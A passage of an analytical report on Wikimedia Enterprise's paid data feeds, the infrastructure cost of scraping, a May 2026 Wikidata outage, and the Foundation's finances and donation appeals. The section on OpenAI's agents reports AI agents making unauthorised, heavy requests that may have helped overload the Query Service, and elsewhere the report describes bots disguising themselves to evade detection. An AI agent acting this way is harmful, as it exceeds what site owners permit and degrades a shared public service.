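That is at most 1% of the articles, but those pages probably include many that people are asking about, such as articles on elections, disasters and recent deaths. The crawler's copy doesn't show which pages have changed since, so the crawler has to fetch every page again. About 98% of the pages it fetches on the second pass would be unchanged.

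With Enterprise, a paying company would do this instead:

1. It downloads the latest daily snapshot. The 142-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second.
2. It connects to the Realtime stream and asks for every English change since just before Enterprise began building the snapshot. Enterprise stores the last 48 hours of changes, which is enough to cover the gap.
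3. It replaces each article when a newer version arrives, and removes pages that volunteers have deleted.

The company would then receive about two changes a second, or 173,000 a day. The crawler makes 8.6 million requests a day, 50 times the number of changes, and its copy of a given page can still be 19 hours old. If its connection fails for an afternoon, the company can request the changes it missed. After an outage of more than two days, it would need the hourly files, and after more than three days, it would need a new snapshot.

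A company can also do much of this without paying. The Foundation has a free public stream that lists edits as they happen, which developers use for projects such as *WikiMonitor*, a live change monitor. The stream doesn't include the updated article, so the company would have to fetch each changed page through the free APIs.

Two edits a second would require about 7,200 requests an hour. The free APIs allow a logged-in program 10,000, so under these assumptions a well-written program could keep up with English Wikipedia on an average day. It might fall behind at busy times, and it would first have to catch up on everything that had changed since the last free bulk copy. It couldn't keep up with all languages combined, because six edits a second would require 21,600 requests an hour.

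### Free and paid accounts

The table compares the two tiers, using Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Pricing* and, for the request rate, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started*.

| | Free account | Paid account |
|---|---|---|
| Single articles | 50,000 requests a month, up to 10 a second | Higher limits, set to the customer's use |
| Snapshot updates | Monthly | Up to daily |
| Snapshot downloads | 30 files and 1,500 partial files a month | Higher limits |
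| Realtime stream and hourly files | No | Yes |
| Structured Contents | Yes (beta) | Yes (beta) |
| Service-level agreement | No | "Up to 99%" |
| Support | Help centre and feedback form | Dedicated team |
| Price | Free | Negotiated |

Wikimedia Enterprise's free tier now allows ten times as many single-article requests as the terms it announced earlier, but provides snapshots once a month instead of twice. Enterprise is giving away more data while keeping more of the fresh data for paying customers, which makes commercial sense if they pay for freshness.

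Some companies still need to pay for volume. Firecrawl makes 2 to 3 million requests a month, 40 to 60 times the free allowance of 50,000. Fetching every English article once within that allowance would take nearly 12 years, though a company could download the free bulk file instead.

If "up to 99%" in the service-level agreement refers to the share of time that the service works, the agreement allows more than seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Commercial cloud services often promise 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes. The public terms don't specify what compensation a customer gets if Enterprise misses the target. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, but their contracts are private.

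### What a free user can't get

The public dumps, APIs and edit stream remain free without an Enterprise account. The dumps also include old versions of articles, which Enterprise doesn't supply. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Structured Contents Initiative*, Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share datasets, also host copies of the English and French editions in the Structured Contents format.

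The need score isn't exclusive to Enterprise either, since Baigutanova and colleagues released the model's code and the Foundation offers its predictions through a public API.

A company that only trains models gets little from paying, because even a free account provides a new snapshot of each wiki every month.

A company has better reasons to pay if it uses Wikipedia for retrieval. No free service delivers the full text of every changed article in every language within seconds, or a new bulk copy every day. A free user can build something similar for one language, but has to write and maintain the software, stay within the speed limits and wait if the service fails. The engineering would be easy for Microsoft or Amazon, so agreed capacity and dedicated support may matter more to them.

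## Why does scraping cost Wikipedia money, and have the deals stopped it?

A crawler can cost the Foundation several times as much as human readers who request the same number of pages, because it requests pages that hardly anyone else reads. In 2025 the Foundation reported that bots caused most of its expensive traffic. It has since tightened its limits on bots and announced contracts with several large AI companies, but scrapers still overloaded one of its services for almost four days in May 2026.

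### Why a bot's request costs more than a reader's

Wikipedia runs on two main data centres, which hold the databases and produce the pages, and five smaller caching centres closer to readers. In July 2025, Petrillo and Müller described this network in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

A cache is a stored copy of a page, kept near readers so that the main servers don't have to produce it again. When someone opens an article, this happens:

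1. The request goes to the nearest caching centre.
2. If that centre has a copy, it sends the copy straight back, and the main data centres do no work.
3. If it has no copy, it passes the request to a main data centre, which looks up the page and returns it.
4. The caching centre keeps the page for the next person who asks.

Suppose 1,000 people in one region open the article on Jimmy Carter within an hour. The first request goes to a main data centre, and the caching centre keeps a copy and answers the other 999. If a crawler instead requests 1,000 articles about village churches and minor asteroids that nobody in the region has opened for weeks, all 1,000 requests go to a main data centre. The crawler views the same number of pages as the readers but causes 1,000 times as much work there. The cached copies of those articles are also of little use, because the next visitor probably won't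 want them.

Real readers and crawlers differ in the same way, but less sharply. In the Foundation's main post on the problem, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explained that people tend to read about similar topics at the same time, while crawlers "bulk read" large numbers of pages, including unpopular ones.

Human activity can also make a cache less useful. When a volunteer edits an article, the stored copies go out of date and the caching centres have to fetch a new one. Petrillo and Müller give the example of the election of Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, when readers rushed to an article that editors were changing constantly, so the caches kept having to replace it. But this involved only one article, and each edit should force only about one new fetch per caching centre, however many people are reading, whereas a crawler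 can force a new fetch with every request.

Images and videos are expensive for a different reason, their size. When Carter died in December 2024, his English article got more than 2.8 million views in a day, and the Foundation's servers handled the load. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled normal network traffic. This filled a few of the Foundation's internet connections for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic.

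People were watching that video, but Mueller and colleagues used it to illustrate their point that scrapers had already used up much of the spare capacity. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units of data a second and normally carries 40. If traffic doubles, it carries 80 and nobody notices. If scraping has raised the normal load to 60, the same doubling needs 120, which is more than the connection can carry.

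It is hard to put a price on a scraped page because the Foundation runs its own servers and isn't billed for each crawler visit. The cost comes later, when the Foundation has to buy more servers and bigger connections than its readers need. In the meantime, its engineers spend time blocking crawlers. An extra million requests might cost almost nothing on a quiet night but could slow the site down for readers during a big news event.

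### What the Foundation measured in 2025

Two findings from the April 2025 post appear in most later accounts of the problem, and both are narrower than they sound.

The first is that Mueller and colleagues measured a 50% increase since January 2024 in the bandwidth (the data sent per second) used to download multimedia, mostly from the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. Petrillo and Müller's slides shortened this to a "50% increase in bandwidth usage", which readers could easily mistake for the growth in all of Wikipedia's traffic.

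According to Mueller and colleagues, the increase came largely from programs that copy images to feed to AI models. They didn't explain how they knew what the programs' owners did with the images, and owners don't normally state a crawler's purpose. AI training is a plausible explanation for the measured 50% increase, given the timing and the demand for image models, but it is partly a guess.

Second, at least 65% of the Foundation's "most expensive traffic", meaning requests that reach the main data centres, came from bots, although bots accounted for only about 35% of page views. The engineers noticed the pattern while moving some of their systems. Only a fraction of the programs making these requests were running the pages' JavaScript, code that a reader's browser usually runs.

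In a comment under the post, Müller (listed there as Mueller) added that the 65% combined bot traffic across all the Foundation's projects. Crawlers also visit its bug tracker and code review sites, which have few human readers and aren't much use as sources of general knowledge.

Bots made 35% of the page views and 65% of the expensive requests, and people made the rest. Per page view, a bot therefore caused about 3.4 times as many expensive requests as a person did, which gives a rough idea of how much more a bot costs. The Foundation would need data centres and engineers even if every crawler disappeared, so the 65% figure shouldn't be read as the bots' share of its hosting costs.

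The true ratio may be lower, because the Foundation was probably undercounting bots. heise online's *Wikipedia*, a news report from October 2025, describes a new analysis in which the Foundation found that bots built to evade its detection had inflated its count of human readers in May 2025. If bots really made 45% of page views, for example, and still caused 65% of the expensive requests, each of their page views would be about 2.3 times as expensive as a person's. But the 65% could also be too low, because it may leave out bots disguised well enough to run JavaScript.

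Petrillo and Müller put Wikipedia and its sister projects at about 25 billion page views a month. If 35% of those came from bots, nearly 9 billion were automated and about 16 billion were human. The human figure is close to the "nearly 15 billion" monthly views that Enterprise gave for Wikipedia in January 2026, which suggests that the two counts are compatible.

The Foundation doesn't appear to have updated either percentage in 2026, and its statements from that year are mostly qualitative. In its March notice about the new API limits, reproduced on Wikimedia Phabricator, it wrote that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load". Wikimedia Deutschland's paper *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes short spikes in traffic, which Wikipedia can easily handle, from the constant stream of bot requests, which it calls a structural problem. Neither document has figures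 that could show whether the load is heavier or lighter than in April 2025.

### Do scrapers have a better option?

The usual advice to anyone who wants all of Wikipedia is to download the dumps, which strain the servers far less than millions of separate requests. But the post attributed the growth in bandwidth to images, and HaeB, a contributor to The Signpost, pointed out in a comment under it that the Foundation hadn't offered a public dump of Commons images for over a decade. So even a company that wanted to avoid straining the servers had no way to do so if it needed the images in bulk.

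HaeB also noticed that the post never mentioned Enterprise, which was strange for an article about AI companies overloading the Foundation's servers. HaeB thought this was probably because Enterprise had no product for media files and so couldn't help.

The robot policy, which the Foundation revised a week after the post, lets crawlers download media, but only two files at a time and at a total speed of 25 megabits a second, less than many home connections. HaeB wondered how long copying Commons would take at that speed. If the average file were 4 megabytes, for example, copying its 144 million files would take nearly six years, and volunteers would have uploaded millions more by then.

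The time it takes to copy Wikimedia Commons matters to volunteers as well as AI companies. The Foundation's principles include a "right to fork", which lets anyone copy a whole project and run it elsewhere, for instance if they think the Foundation has gone wrong. People can't make much use of that legal right if copying Commons takes six years.

Müller replied that the problem was much wider than Commons. Companies that scrape the whole web want one tool that works everywhere and have little interest in a special arrangement for one site. The Foundation also saw crawlers copying material that its dumps and Enterprise already provided. Another employee, Jonathan Tweed, had said that the Foundation was considering new image dumps or some form of speed-limited access, and that it never intended to block all image downloads.

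HaeB's criticism seems right about images, but Müller's reply seems right about text, since companies scrape English Wikipedia even though anyone can download its text in an afternoon. A better free alternative would probably help with Commons, but the experience with text suggests that many scrapers would ignore it.

### How the limits on bots have tightened

Until 2025, the Foundation relied mainly on crawler operators to follow its rules voluntarily. Wikipedia, like most websites, publishes a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. Petrillo and Müller reported that some crawlers were ignoring the file, getting around speed limits and giving false identities.

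The Wikimedia Foundation's April 2025 revision of its robot policy was the first since 2009, according to *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, session notes from a Wikimedia developers' event posted on Phabricator. Under the new version, operators should check whether a data dump would meet their needs before they make live requests. A December 2025 copy of the policy also includes an instruction to wait five seconds after any API request that takes more than a second to answer, since a slow answer usually means the request used a lot of server resources.

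The next step was to find out who was making the requests. A program requesting a web page can send a label called a User-Agent, which might be "Firefox" for a browser or include the owner's name for a crawler. The Foundation requires bots to identify themselves with this label, but a program can put anything there. Wikitech's *Bot traffic*, a page of the Foundation's technical documentation, describes scrapers that use the name of a well-known crawler to try to avoid a ban.

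To catch them, the Foundation asks crawler operators to publish the network addresses they use. If a request carries a search engine's name but comes from an address that isn't on that company's list, it is probably fake. The check doesn't catch a bot that claims to be a person using Firefox, because no one publishes a list of ordinary people's addresses.

By January 2026 the Foundation was enforcing the labelling rule more strictly, and some of the first known to be affected were projects that support Wikipedia. On 8 January the Wiki Education Dashboard, a site that teachers use to run Wikipedia assignments, reported that the Foundation's servers were refusing its login requests. The reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026) was that the Dashboard seemed to be breaking the User-Agent policy and had run into the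 stricter limits for bots that did so.

The Foundation began applying the new API limits to anonymous programs and browsers on 12 March and planned to add limits for logged-in users in early April. *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* also lists a cap of 1,000 requests an hour for browsers that aren't logged in. This cap covers features such as the previews that appear when a reader points at a link. A program that goes over its limit gets an error message and normally a time to wait before trying again.

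The day after the first limits began, a volunteer who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month complained that two tools for describing images on Commons had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), a software engineer at the Foundation, replied on a developers' mailing list that the Foundation didn't want to break community tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". He wrote that the tools should work again if they made their users log in or ran on the Foundation's hosting service.

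Kinzler's reply largely explains why limits on bots are awkward. A volunteer's editing tool and a commercial scraper may send identical requests and differ only in what their owners do with the responses, which the Foundation can't see. It can require a login, but that puts the same burden on a hobbyist who wrote a small program years ago as on a company with a department to handle such requirements.

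Logins also make it harder to serve stored copies, so the Foundation used to advise bots against logging in. It now wants them to log in so that it knows who sent each request, and it has accepted some risk that requests will become more expensive. It said in March that it didn't expect much effect and would work on caching for logged-in bots over the following year.

### Why scrapers still get through

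The limit for anonymous programs applies to each network address, so a scraper can avoid it by using many addresses. Fetching every English article through the API would take about 19 months from one address, but 14 hours from 1,000 addresses, without any of them exceeding the limit. If the Foundation lowered the limit, people at universities or on mobile networks would reach it first, because thousands of them may share one address.

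Detecting disguised bots by their behaviour works better, though scrapers and those trying to block them keep adapting to each other. Crawlers that don't run JavaScript stood out in the Foundation's 2025 analysis. But before Firecrawl became a customer, it used screenless browsers, which can run JavaScript. A scraper built the same way would probably pass that test.

The Foundation could stop most of this scraping by requiring a login to read Wikipedia. Petrillo and Müller ruled that out as contrary to its mission of giving everyone access to knowledge. As long as anyone can read articles anonymously, a persistent scraper probably can too.

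### The outage of May 2026

The Foundation's engineers have described in detail one failure of these defences, which involved the Query Service of Wikidata, the sister project that stores facts in a form computers can use. The service answers questions such as "Which lighthouses in Norway were built before 1880?"

Caches help little with such questions because few people want that exact list of lighthouses, while thousands may want the same article. The database usually has to compute each answer from scratch, which takes far longer for some questions than for others.

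According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' record of the outage, "aggressive scrapers" started sending queries on Thursday 7 May. The trouble then spread in stages:

1. The database in one of the two main data centres became overloaded, and many users' queries ran out of time before they got an answer.
2. The overloaded database began turning away requests to protect itself. These included requests from the Foundation's own program for adding new facts, so its answers went out of date.
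3. When the data fell too far behind, a safety feature began slowing down requests to Wikidata itself, including those of people who had never used the Query Service.

On Friday the engineers took the affected servers out of use to let them catch up, and limited the programs that seemed to be causing the load. The outage continued all weekend. On Monday they read the service's logs and found a scraper they had missed. Once they limited it, the number of failed queries returned to normal.

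The engineers had missed this scraper because they had chosen their first targets from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all the Foundation's sites. Programs that make an enormous number of requests are easy to find in such a sample, but a program that makes relatively few is easy to miss, even if each request keeps the database busy for a long time. For example, a scraper that sent 100 difficult queries an hour would appear in the sample less than once an hour on average. The engineers didn't publish how many queries the missed scraper sent, so this may not be exactly what happened.

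Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026), which draws on the Foundation's incident report, says the outage lasted just under 95 hours. At its worst, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old. The emergency limits also affected legitimate users, and the Foundation later lifted them.

Scrapers were only part of the cause of the May failure. The Query Service depends on Blazegraph, a database program whose developers abandoned it in 2018. In April 2025 a Foundation engineer wrote that it was becoming less stable as Wikidata grew. Scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026, and the hasty block that followed shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. A sturdier service might well have survived the same traffic in May, but replacing Blazegraph would also cost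 the Foundation money.

### What the Foundation said about OpenAI's agents

The engineers' report on the outage didn't name the scrapers' owners. Five months later, on 5 October, the Foundation published a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, about AI agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), the agents made millions of requests to the public APIs, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which "may have contributed" to the May outage. The Foundation also found other unauthorised activity by the agents on its sites, but no evidence that they had compromised its data.

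Millions of pages is very little by Wikipedia's standards. Even 10 million would be about 0.1% of the automated page views in a single month, if the 2025 figures still hold. Spread over several months, the crawling would have added very little to Wikipedia's own traffic. According to Novaknown, most of the crawling was on Wikidata and Commons.

The queries are more serious because they went to a fragile service that can't rely on caches. If the agents had sent 500,000 queries during the four-day outage, for example, that would have averaged about one and a half per second. Whether this was enough to overload the database depends on how difficult the queries were and when the agents sent them, and the published accounts of the statement don't give the dates.

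OpenAI may therefore have played a part in the outage, but this hasn't been proven. The Foundation worded its statements cautiously and hasn't said whether the scraper its engineers found on the Monday was OpenAI's. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment from the cybersecurity news site The Record (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

The Foundation apparently needed an investigation to learn that one of the best-known AI companies had been sending it this traffic. It began looking only after reading reports of similar behaviour elsewhere, and it relied partly on research by outside groups, including the AI evaluator METR. According to Muncaster, Deckelmann was worried by how hard the traffic had been to trace, and wanted AI companies at least to make their systems easy for nonprofit website owners to identify. The Foundation's bot rules already require this.

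Agents may also make limits harder to design. The owner of a conventional crawler decides to copy a website and could read its robot policy first. An agent chooses which sites to visit while it works on a task, so its operator may not know that it is using Wikidata. Petrillo and Müller had already found in 2025 that large companies didn't always know what their crawlers were doing, and that several teams at one company might be collecting the same data.

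### Did the deals end unpaid scraping?

The deals have not stopped the scraping. The Foundation described the automated load as unsustainable in March 2026, less than seven weeks after it announced the deals. Scrapers overloaded the Query Service in May, and the Foundation was still slowing some of them down in July.

It is harder to tell whether the deals have reduced scraping. As the Foundation has argued, a company that switches from crawling to Enterprise should put less load on the servers. But the Foundation doesn't appear to have published figures on how much traffic its customers have moved or whether they have stopped scraping.

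Firecrawl is the only customer whose earlier scraping volume is public. It made 2 to 3 million requests a month. If all of that traffic has moved to Enterprise, that has eliminated roughly one in 3,000 of the Foundation's automated page views. Amazon or Microsoft could have scraped far more, but neither has published a number.

The history of the deals gives some reason to doubt that they have stopped the scraping. Google, and probably Amazon and Meta too, were already customers when the Foundation reported in April 2025 that bots were behind 65% of its most expensive traffic. Signing up a few very large companies therefore isn't enough to bring the total load down. We can't tell from this whether any of them was still scraping, since other companies could have caused the growth, and the load might have been even heavier without the contracts.

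Part of the reason is that Enterprise doesn't replace everything that bots take. Its three APIs deliver articles but don't handle Wikidata queries. In April 2025, Enterprise also had no visible product for Commons images, which drove the 50% growth in multimedia bandwidth. Even if every AI company had signed a contract for article text, image scrapers would have had little reason to stop.

The October statement is weak evidence about the deals, because OpenAI isn't known to be a customer. Its agents' traffic shows that companies outside the programme were still using the free services heavily. It doesn't show whether Microsoft or Perplexity stopped scraping, and their deals may not have required them to.

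The Foundation could settle much of this by asking each customer for its crawlers' addresses and comparing their traffic before and after the contract began. It could also measure the bots' share of expensive traffic again, using the same definition as in 2025 and allowing for the disguised bots it has since learned to recognise. If customers' crawling had fallen sharply while the total stayed high, Enterprise would be working and the remaining problem would be companies that don't pay. If customers' crawling hadn't fallen, the Foundation would have a good reason to require them to stop scraping in its next contracts.

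## How much money do the deals bring in?

Enterprise brought in $8.3 million between July 2024 and June 2025, about 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and made a profit of $3.9 million. That profit would cover Wikipedia's hosting for a year, or the Foundation's total expenses for about a week.

The figures are older than the January 2026 announcement. The Foundation's fiscal year runs from 1 July to 30 June, so income from contracts that began after June 2025 belongs in the 2025–26 accounts. Enterprise had published its 2024–25 report by 1 December 2025, so the next one is due around the end of 2026.

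### Enterprise's accounts

The table uses Wikimedia Enterprise's 2024–25 financial report. The 1.8% is calculated from the Foundation's total revenue of $185.4 million in 2023–24.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Profit or loss after tax | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Share of the Foundation's revenue | 1.8% | 4.0% |
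| Customers on the paid tier at year's end | – | 13 |

Revenue rose by 148% and expenses by only 18%. This is normal for a data service, because a daily snapshot of English Wikipedia costs about the same to produce for ten customers as for one. Hosting, software and customer support cost $1.2 million, or 14% of revenue, and most of the other spending was on staff. Revenue from a new contract is therefore almost all profit, unless the customer needs something unusual.

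Enterprise's report doesn't identify the contracts that caused the jump. Amazon's and Meta's are plausible candidates, since both companies had probably signed before January 2025. If so, the $8.3 million already includes much of the money from the deals that were publicized a year later, and not all five companies' payments would be new income in the next report.

Enterprise aimed to increase revenue by at least 10% in 2025–26, which would bring it to about $9.1 million. Managers often set cautious minimums, but this target also suggests that Enterprise did not expect Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity to double its revenue again.

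The profit is also smaller over a longer period. Enterprise lost about $3.2 million between January 2022 and June 2024, so its total profit by June 2025 was $646,000, which the Foundation spends in about 30 hours. Wikimedia Enterprise says this total profit means it has repaid the Foundation's initial investment. But the total starts a few months after the service launched, so it may leave out some of the earlier cost of building the service.

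For tax purposes, almost all of this income counts as royalties. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024–25 lists $8,267,917 in royalties and $30,000 in service revenue, which together exactly match Enterprise's total income. US charities generally pay no tax on royalties, and Enterprise paid only about $8,000 in income tax. A royalty is normally a payment for using someone's property. Here the property is presumably the data feeds and software, since the Foundation doesn't own the articles.

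### Why the average per customer says little

Dividing $8.3 million by 13 customers gives an average of about $640,000 each, but this is not a reliable estimate of the typical price of an Enterprise contract.

Some of the 13 were on trials, and others had contracts to give goods or services instead of money. If three were on trials and two gave goods or services, the other eight would have paid just over $1 million each on average. If three of those eight were large companies paying $2 million each, the remaining five would have averaged about $460,000. The published total is equally consistent with all of these cases.

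The number of customers is also a count on one day, 30 June 2025, while the revenue covers a year. A company that signed in May would count as a full customer but might add two months of revenue at most, depending on how Enterprise records income.

The 13 also cannot be matched to names. The January roster listed 11, and some of those may have signed after June, so at least two of the 13 had either left by January or stayed anonymous, which Enterprise allows.

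### How much $8.3 million matters to the Foundation

Of the $205.4 million that the Foundation received in 2024–25, $187.6 million, or 91%, came from donations and grants. Interest and dividends brought in $8.5 million, slightly more than Enterprise did. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes Enterprise, together with donations, as the Foundation's chief source of revenue, but the accounts don't support this.

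The tax return also lists $8.25 million that the Foundation paid in fees for processing donations, such as charges on card payments. That is almost exactly equal to Enterprise's revenue.

Donations are also cheaper to raise. In 2024–25, the Foundation spent $21.8 million on fundraising, or about 12 cents for each dollar donated, while Enterprise spent 53 cents for each dollar of revenue. The comparison is a bit unfair to Enterprise, because it has to build and run a product, and its costs should rise slowly as it signs more customers.

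Enterprise looks more important as a source of growth. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), published in The Signpost, reported the Foundation's record year. Revenue rose by $20 million, and Enterprise supplied about a quarter of the increase. If Enterprise added that much every year, it would soon supply a large part of the budget, but a 10% rise in its revenue would add only $830,000.

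Some of the deals' value may not appear as revenue. Wikimedia Enterprise wrote that its long-term contracts had helped reduce the burden of scraping on the free public servers, but it did not say how much money this saved.

### Are the companies paying their fair share?

In January, Wales said that AI companies should pay their fair share of the costs they create for Wikipedia. To judge whether customers do, we need to know how much they pay and which costs to compare that with.

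Profit measures the deals' contribution better than revenue does. Running Enterprise cost $4.4 million of the $8.3 million in revenue, leaving only about $3.9 million to help pay for anything else.

The choice of which cost to compare against makes an even bigger difference. The Foundation's internet hosting costs for 2024–25 are commonly quoted as about $3.5 million. The tax return doesn't list hosting separately, so the figure can't be checked there, but it is plausible because audited accounts from the Wikimedia Foundation (2023) list $3,120,819 for 2022–23. The table compares Enterprise with the $3.5 million figure and with three broader measures.

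| The Foundation's costs in 2024–25 | Amount | Enterprise's revenue would cover | Enterprise's profit would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | About $3.5 million | 2.4 times the cost | 1.1 times the cost |
| Hosting and equipment | About $8.1 million | About all of it | 48% |
| The whole technology programme | $85.8 million | 10% | 4.5% |
| All spending | $189.7 million | 4% | 2% |

By the first measure, the customers' payments slightly exceed Wikipedia's hosting bill. The Foundation owns its servers, so that bill probably consists mostly of data-centre space, electricity and internet connections. It leaves out the servers themselves and the people who maintain them.

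The second row adds $4.6 million for depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $10,000 server that lasts five years, for example, counts as a $2,000 expense each year. The $4.6 million also covers some things unrelated to crawlers, probably including Enterprise's own software.

The technology programme includes the engineers and research, design and legal support. Staff are by far the Foundation's largest expense, at $108.9 million across the whole organisation. However, most of the technology budget pays for things that readers and editors need, such as editing tools and mobile apps, and it wouldn't be fair to charge Amazon for those.

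Wales's argument depends on how much of these costs the bots cause, but the Foundation hasn't published an estimate. It did find that at least 65% of its most expensive traffic came from bots. Attributing 65% of hosting and equipment costs to bots would put their share at about $5.3 million, although the Foundation would need data centres even without them. Enterprise's profit would cover nearly three quarters of that amount.

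That $5.3 million is for all bots, including search engines, volunteers' tools and scrapers whose owners pay nothing. Enterprise's customers caused only some of it, so they probably paid for more hardware than they used, and perhaps a good deal more.

Adding engineers' time could reverse this. If 20 engineers worked full time on bot traffic at $250,000 each, that would add $5 million and roughly double the bill, but the actual number of engineers could be five or fifty. Whether the customers cover the costs they cause depends mostly on how many hours the Foundation's staff spend dealing with crawlers, which only the Foundation could tell us.

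The available accounts show a moderate increase in hosting costs, which are a small part of the budget. If the $3.5 million figure is right, hosting rose by about 12% in the two years to June 2025. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports that Wales said crawlers had made the cost of hosting, memory and servers skyrocket. That claim is stronger than these accounts support, though hosting doesn't include memory or servers, and costs may have risen much faster since June 2025.

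I would read the numbers differently under Becker's argument that companies should pay because their products depend on Wikipedia. Enterprise already charges about seven times the direct cost of delivering the data, so its prices can't be based on delivery costs alone. But $8.3 million is a tiny sum for customers that include Google, and I doubt Wikipedia is worth so little to them.

### What other publishers get

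AI companies have reportedly paid some publishers far more. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. That figure is believable, since Reddit disclosed in a stock-market filing that month that its data contracts were worth a total of $203 million over two to three years.

In May 2024, The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, at more than $250 million, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. In July 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for its news, recipes and sports coverage.

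| Seller | Buyer | Reported price per year | Compared with Enterprise's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million | 7 times |
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $50 million, partly in credits | 6 times |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million | 2.4 to 3 times |
| The Foundation | All Enterprise customers | $8.3 million | – |

A single buyer therefore pays The New York Times at least twice as much as all of Enterprise's customers together paid the Foundation. These prices come from press reports about private contracts, which may include conditions that change how much the seller receives.

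Publishers may also want things other than cash. *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* (Kerr, 2026) reports that the British magazine publisher Future renewed its partnership with OpenAI in December 2026 and planned to give all its staff the business version of ChatGPT. The value of software included in a deal depends on what the publisher would otherwise have paid for it, as with the credits in News Corp's agreement.

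A buyer will normally pay no more than it would lose without the deal, and an AI company that turns down a deal with Enterprise loses very little. Enterprise's lower prices therefore don't mean that AI companies value Wikipedia less.

A company that wants a current copy of every article in every language could hire six engineers at $300,000 each to build the feed from free sources, and spend another $200,000 on computers. That would cost $2 million a year, so the company has little reason to pay Enterprise much more, except for reliability or goodwill. This is true whether the articles earn the company $10 million or $10 billion, because it can use them without paying Enterprise.

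Amazon needs a deal with The New York Times more than it needs one with Wikipedia, because without it Amazon would have to stop using the newspaper's articles or risk a lawsuit. The newspaper can therefore ask for a share of what its articles are worth to Amazon, as well as the cost of delivering them.

The Foundation can't withhold the text, but it can make the free ways of getting it less convenient. Each new speed limit makes it a little more expensive for companies to collect the text themselves, which should raise the price they will pay the Foundation. The effect is limited because the dumps are free and other websites already have copies.

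Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is a closer comparison to Wikipedia than a newspaper is. Its users also publish their writing under CC BY-SA, and *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports that the company's main business has shifted from advertising to repackaging its data for AI training. So a free licence doesn't prevent a site from building a business on its data. But Stack Overflow has been more willing than the Foundation to restrict access, and in 2024 it began asking people who download its free data dumps to log in and agree not to use them to train language models. The Foundation could hardly do the same without giving up its principle that anyone may copy a whole project and run it elsewhere.

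Newspaper prices would also push the Foundation over its own limit of 30% of revenue from commercial sales. If the five companies named in January each paid $20 million a year, the total would be $100 million, about a third of its revenue.

### The dispute over donations and reserves

Wikipedia still asks readers for donations despite the deals. In a late 2026 appeal, the Foundation told British readers that rising hardware costs were making the site more expensive to keep free. People on social media criticized the appeal because they thought the Foundation already had plenty of money, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026).

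The Foundation answered that infrastructure, security and automated traffic cost money and that it needs continuing support from readers. It also pointed to changes in how people use the internet.

The IBTimes UK article calls the $328 million "reserves" in its headline and "assets" in its picture caption. Assets are everything an organisation owns, including things it can't spend, such as servers, while reserves are the money it could use if its income stopped.

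The tax return allows a rough estimate of the reserves in June 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation then had total assets of $310.8 million, so the $328 million probably comes from a later balance sheet. It had $213.3 million in investments and $72.5 million in cash and savings. Subtracting its $14.2 million in debts leaves about $272 million, enough for 17 months at that year's rate of spending.

Advisers to nonprofits often recommend at least three to six months of reserves, so this is a comfortable position. It was also improving, as the Foundation received $15.6 million more than it spent in 2024–25. Beutler Ink, a consultancy that follows Wikipedia, summarized the Foundation's finances under the heading "Cozy coffers" in *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*.

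The Foundation's critics sometimes leave out the Wikimedia Endowment, a permanent fund meant to support Wikipedia in the long term. The endowment reached its $100 million target in 2021. It became a separate nonprofit in September 2023 and now publishes its own accounts, as Oltrepier and colleagues noted. Its money therefore comes on top of the 17 months, although the Foundation can't simply spend it in a bad year.

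The Foundation's investments don't earn enough to run Wikipedia as it is now, though some critics argue that it could rely on them alone. Investment income and the increase in the value of its holdings came to about $16 million in 2024–25, twice the cost of hosting and equipment but only enough to pay about 15% of the staff. That wouldn't cover much of the current engineering work, such as repairing servers, fixing security holes and preventing outages. The $16 million also includes gains on paper that a fall in the stock market could wipe out.

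The appeal's point about hardware is weaker. Hardware costs may well have risen, but hosting and equipment made up only about 4% of the Foundation's spending in 2024–25. Even if both had doubled, the extra $8 million would have used about half of that year's surplus. A reader who gives £10 because of server prices is mostly paying for people, which is reasonable but isn't what the appeal emphasised.

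Many of Wikipedia's own volunteers made a similar complaint in 2022 about the wording of a donation appeal. They considered it unethical because it made Wikipedia seem close to financial ruin when its finances were strong, according to The Hustle's *Wikipedia's donation request drama*. The Foundation had raised $165.2 million that fiscal year from more than 13 million donations.

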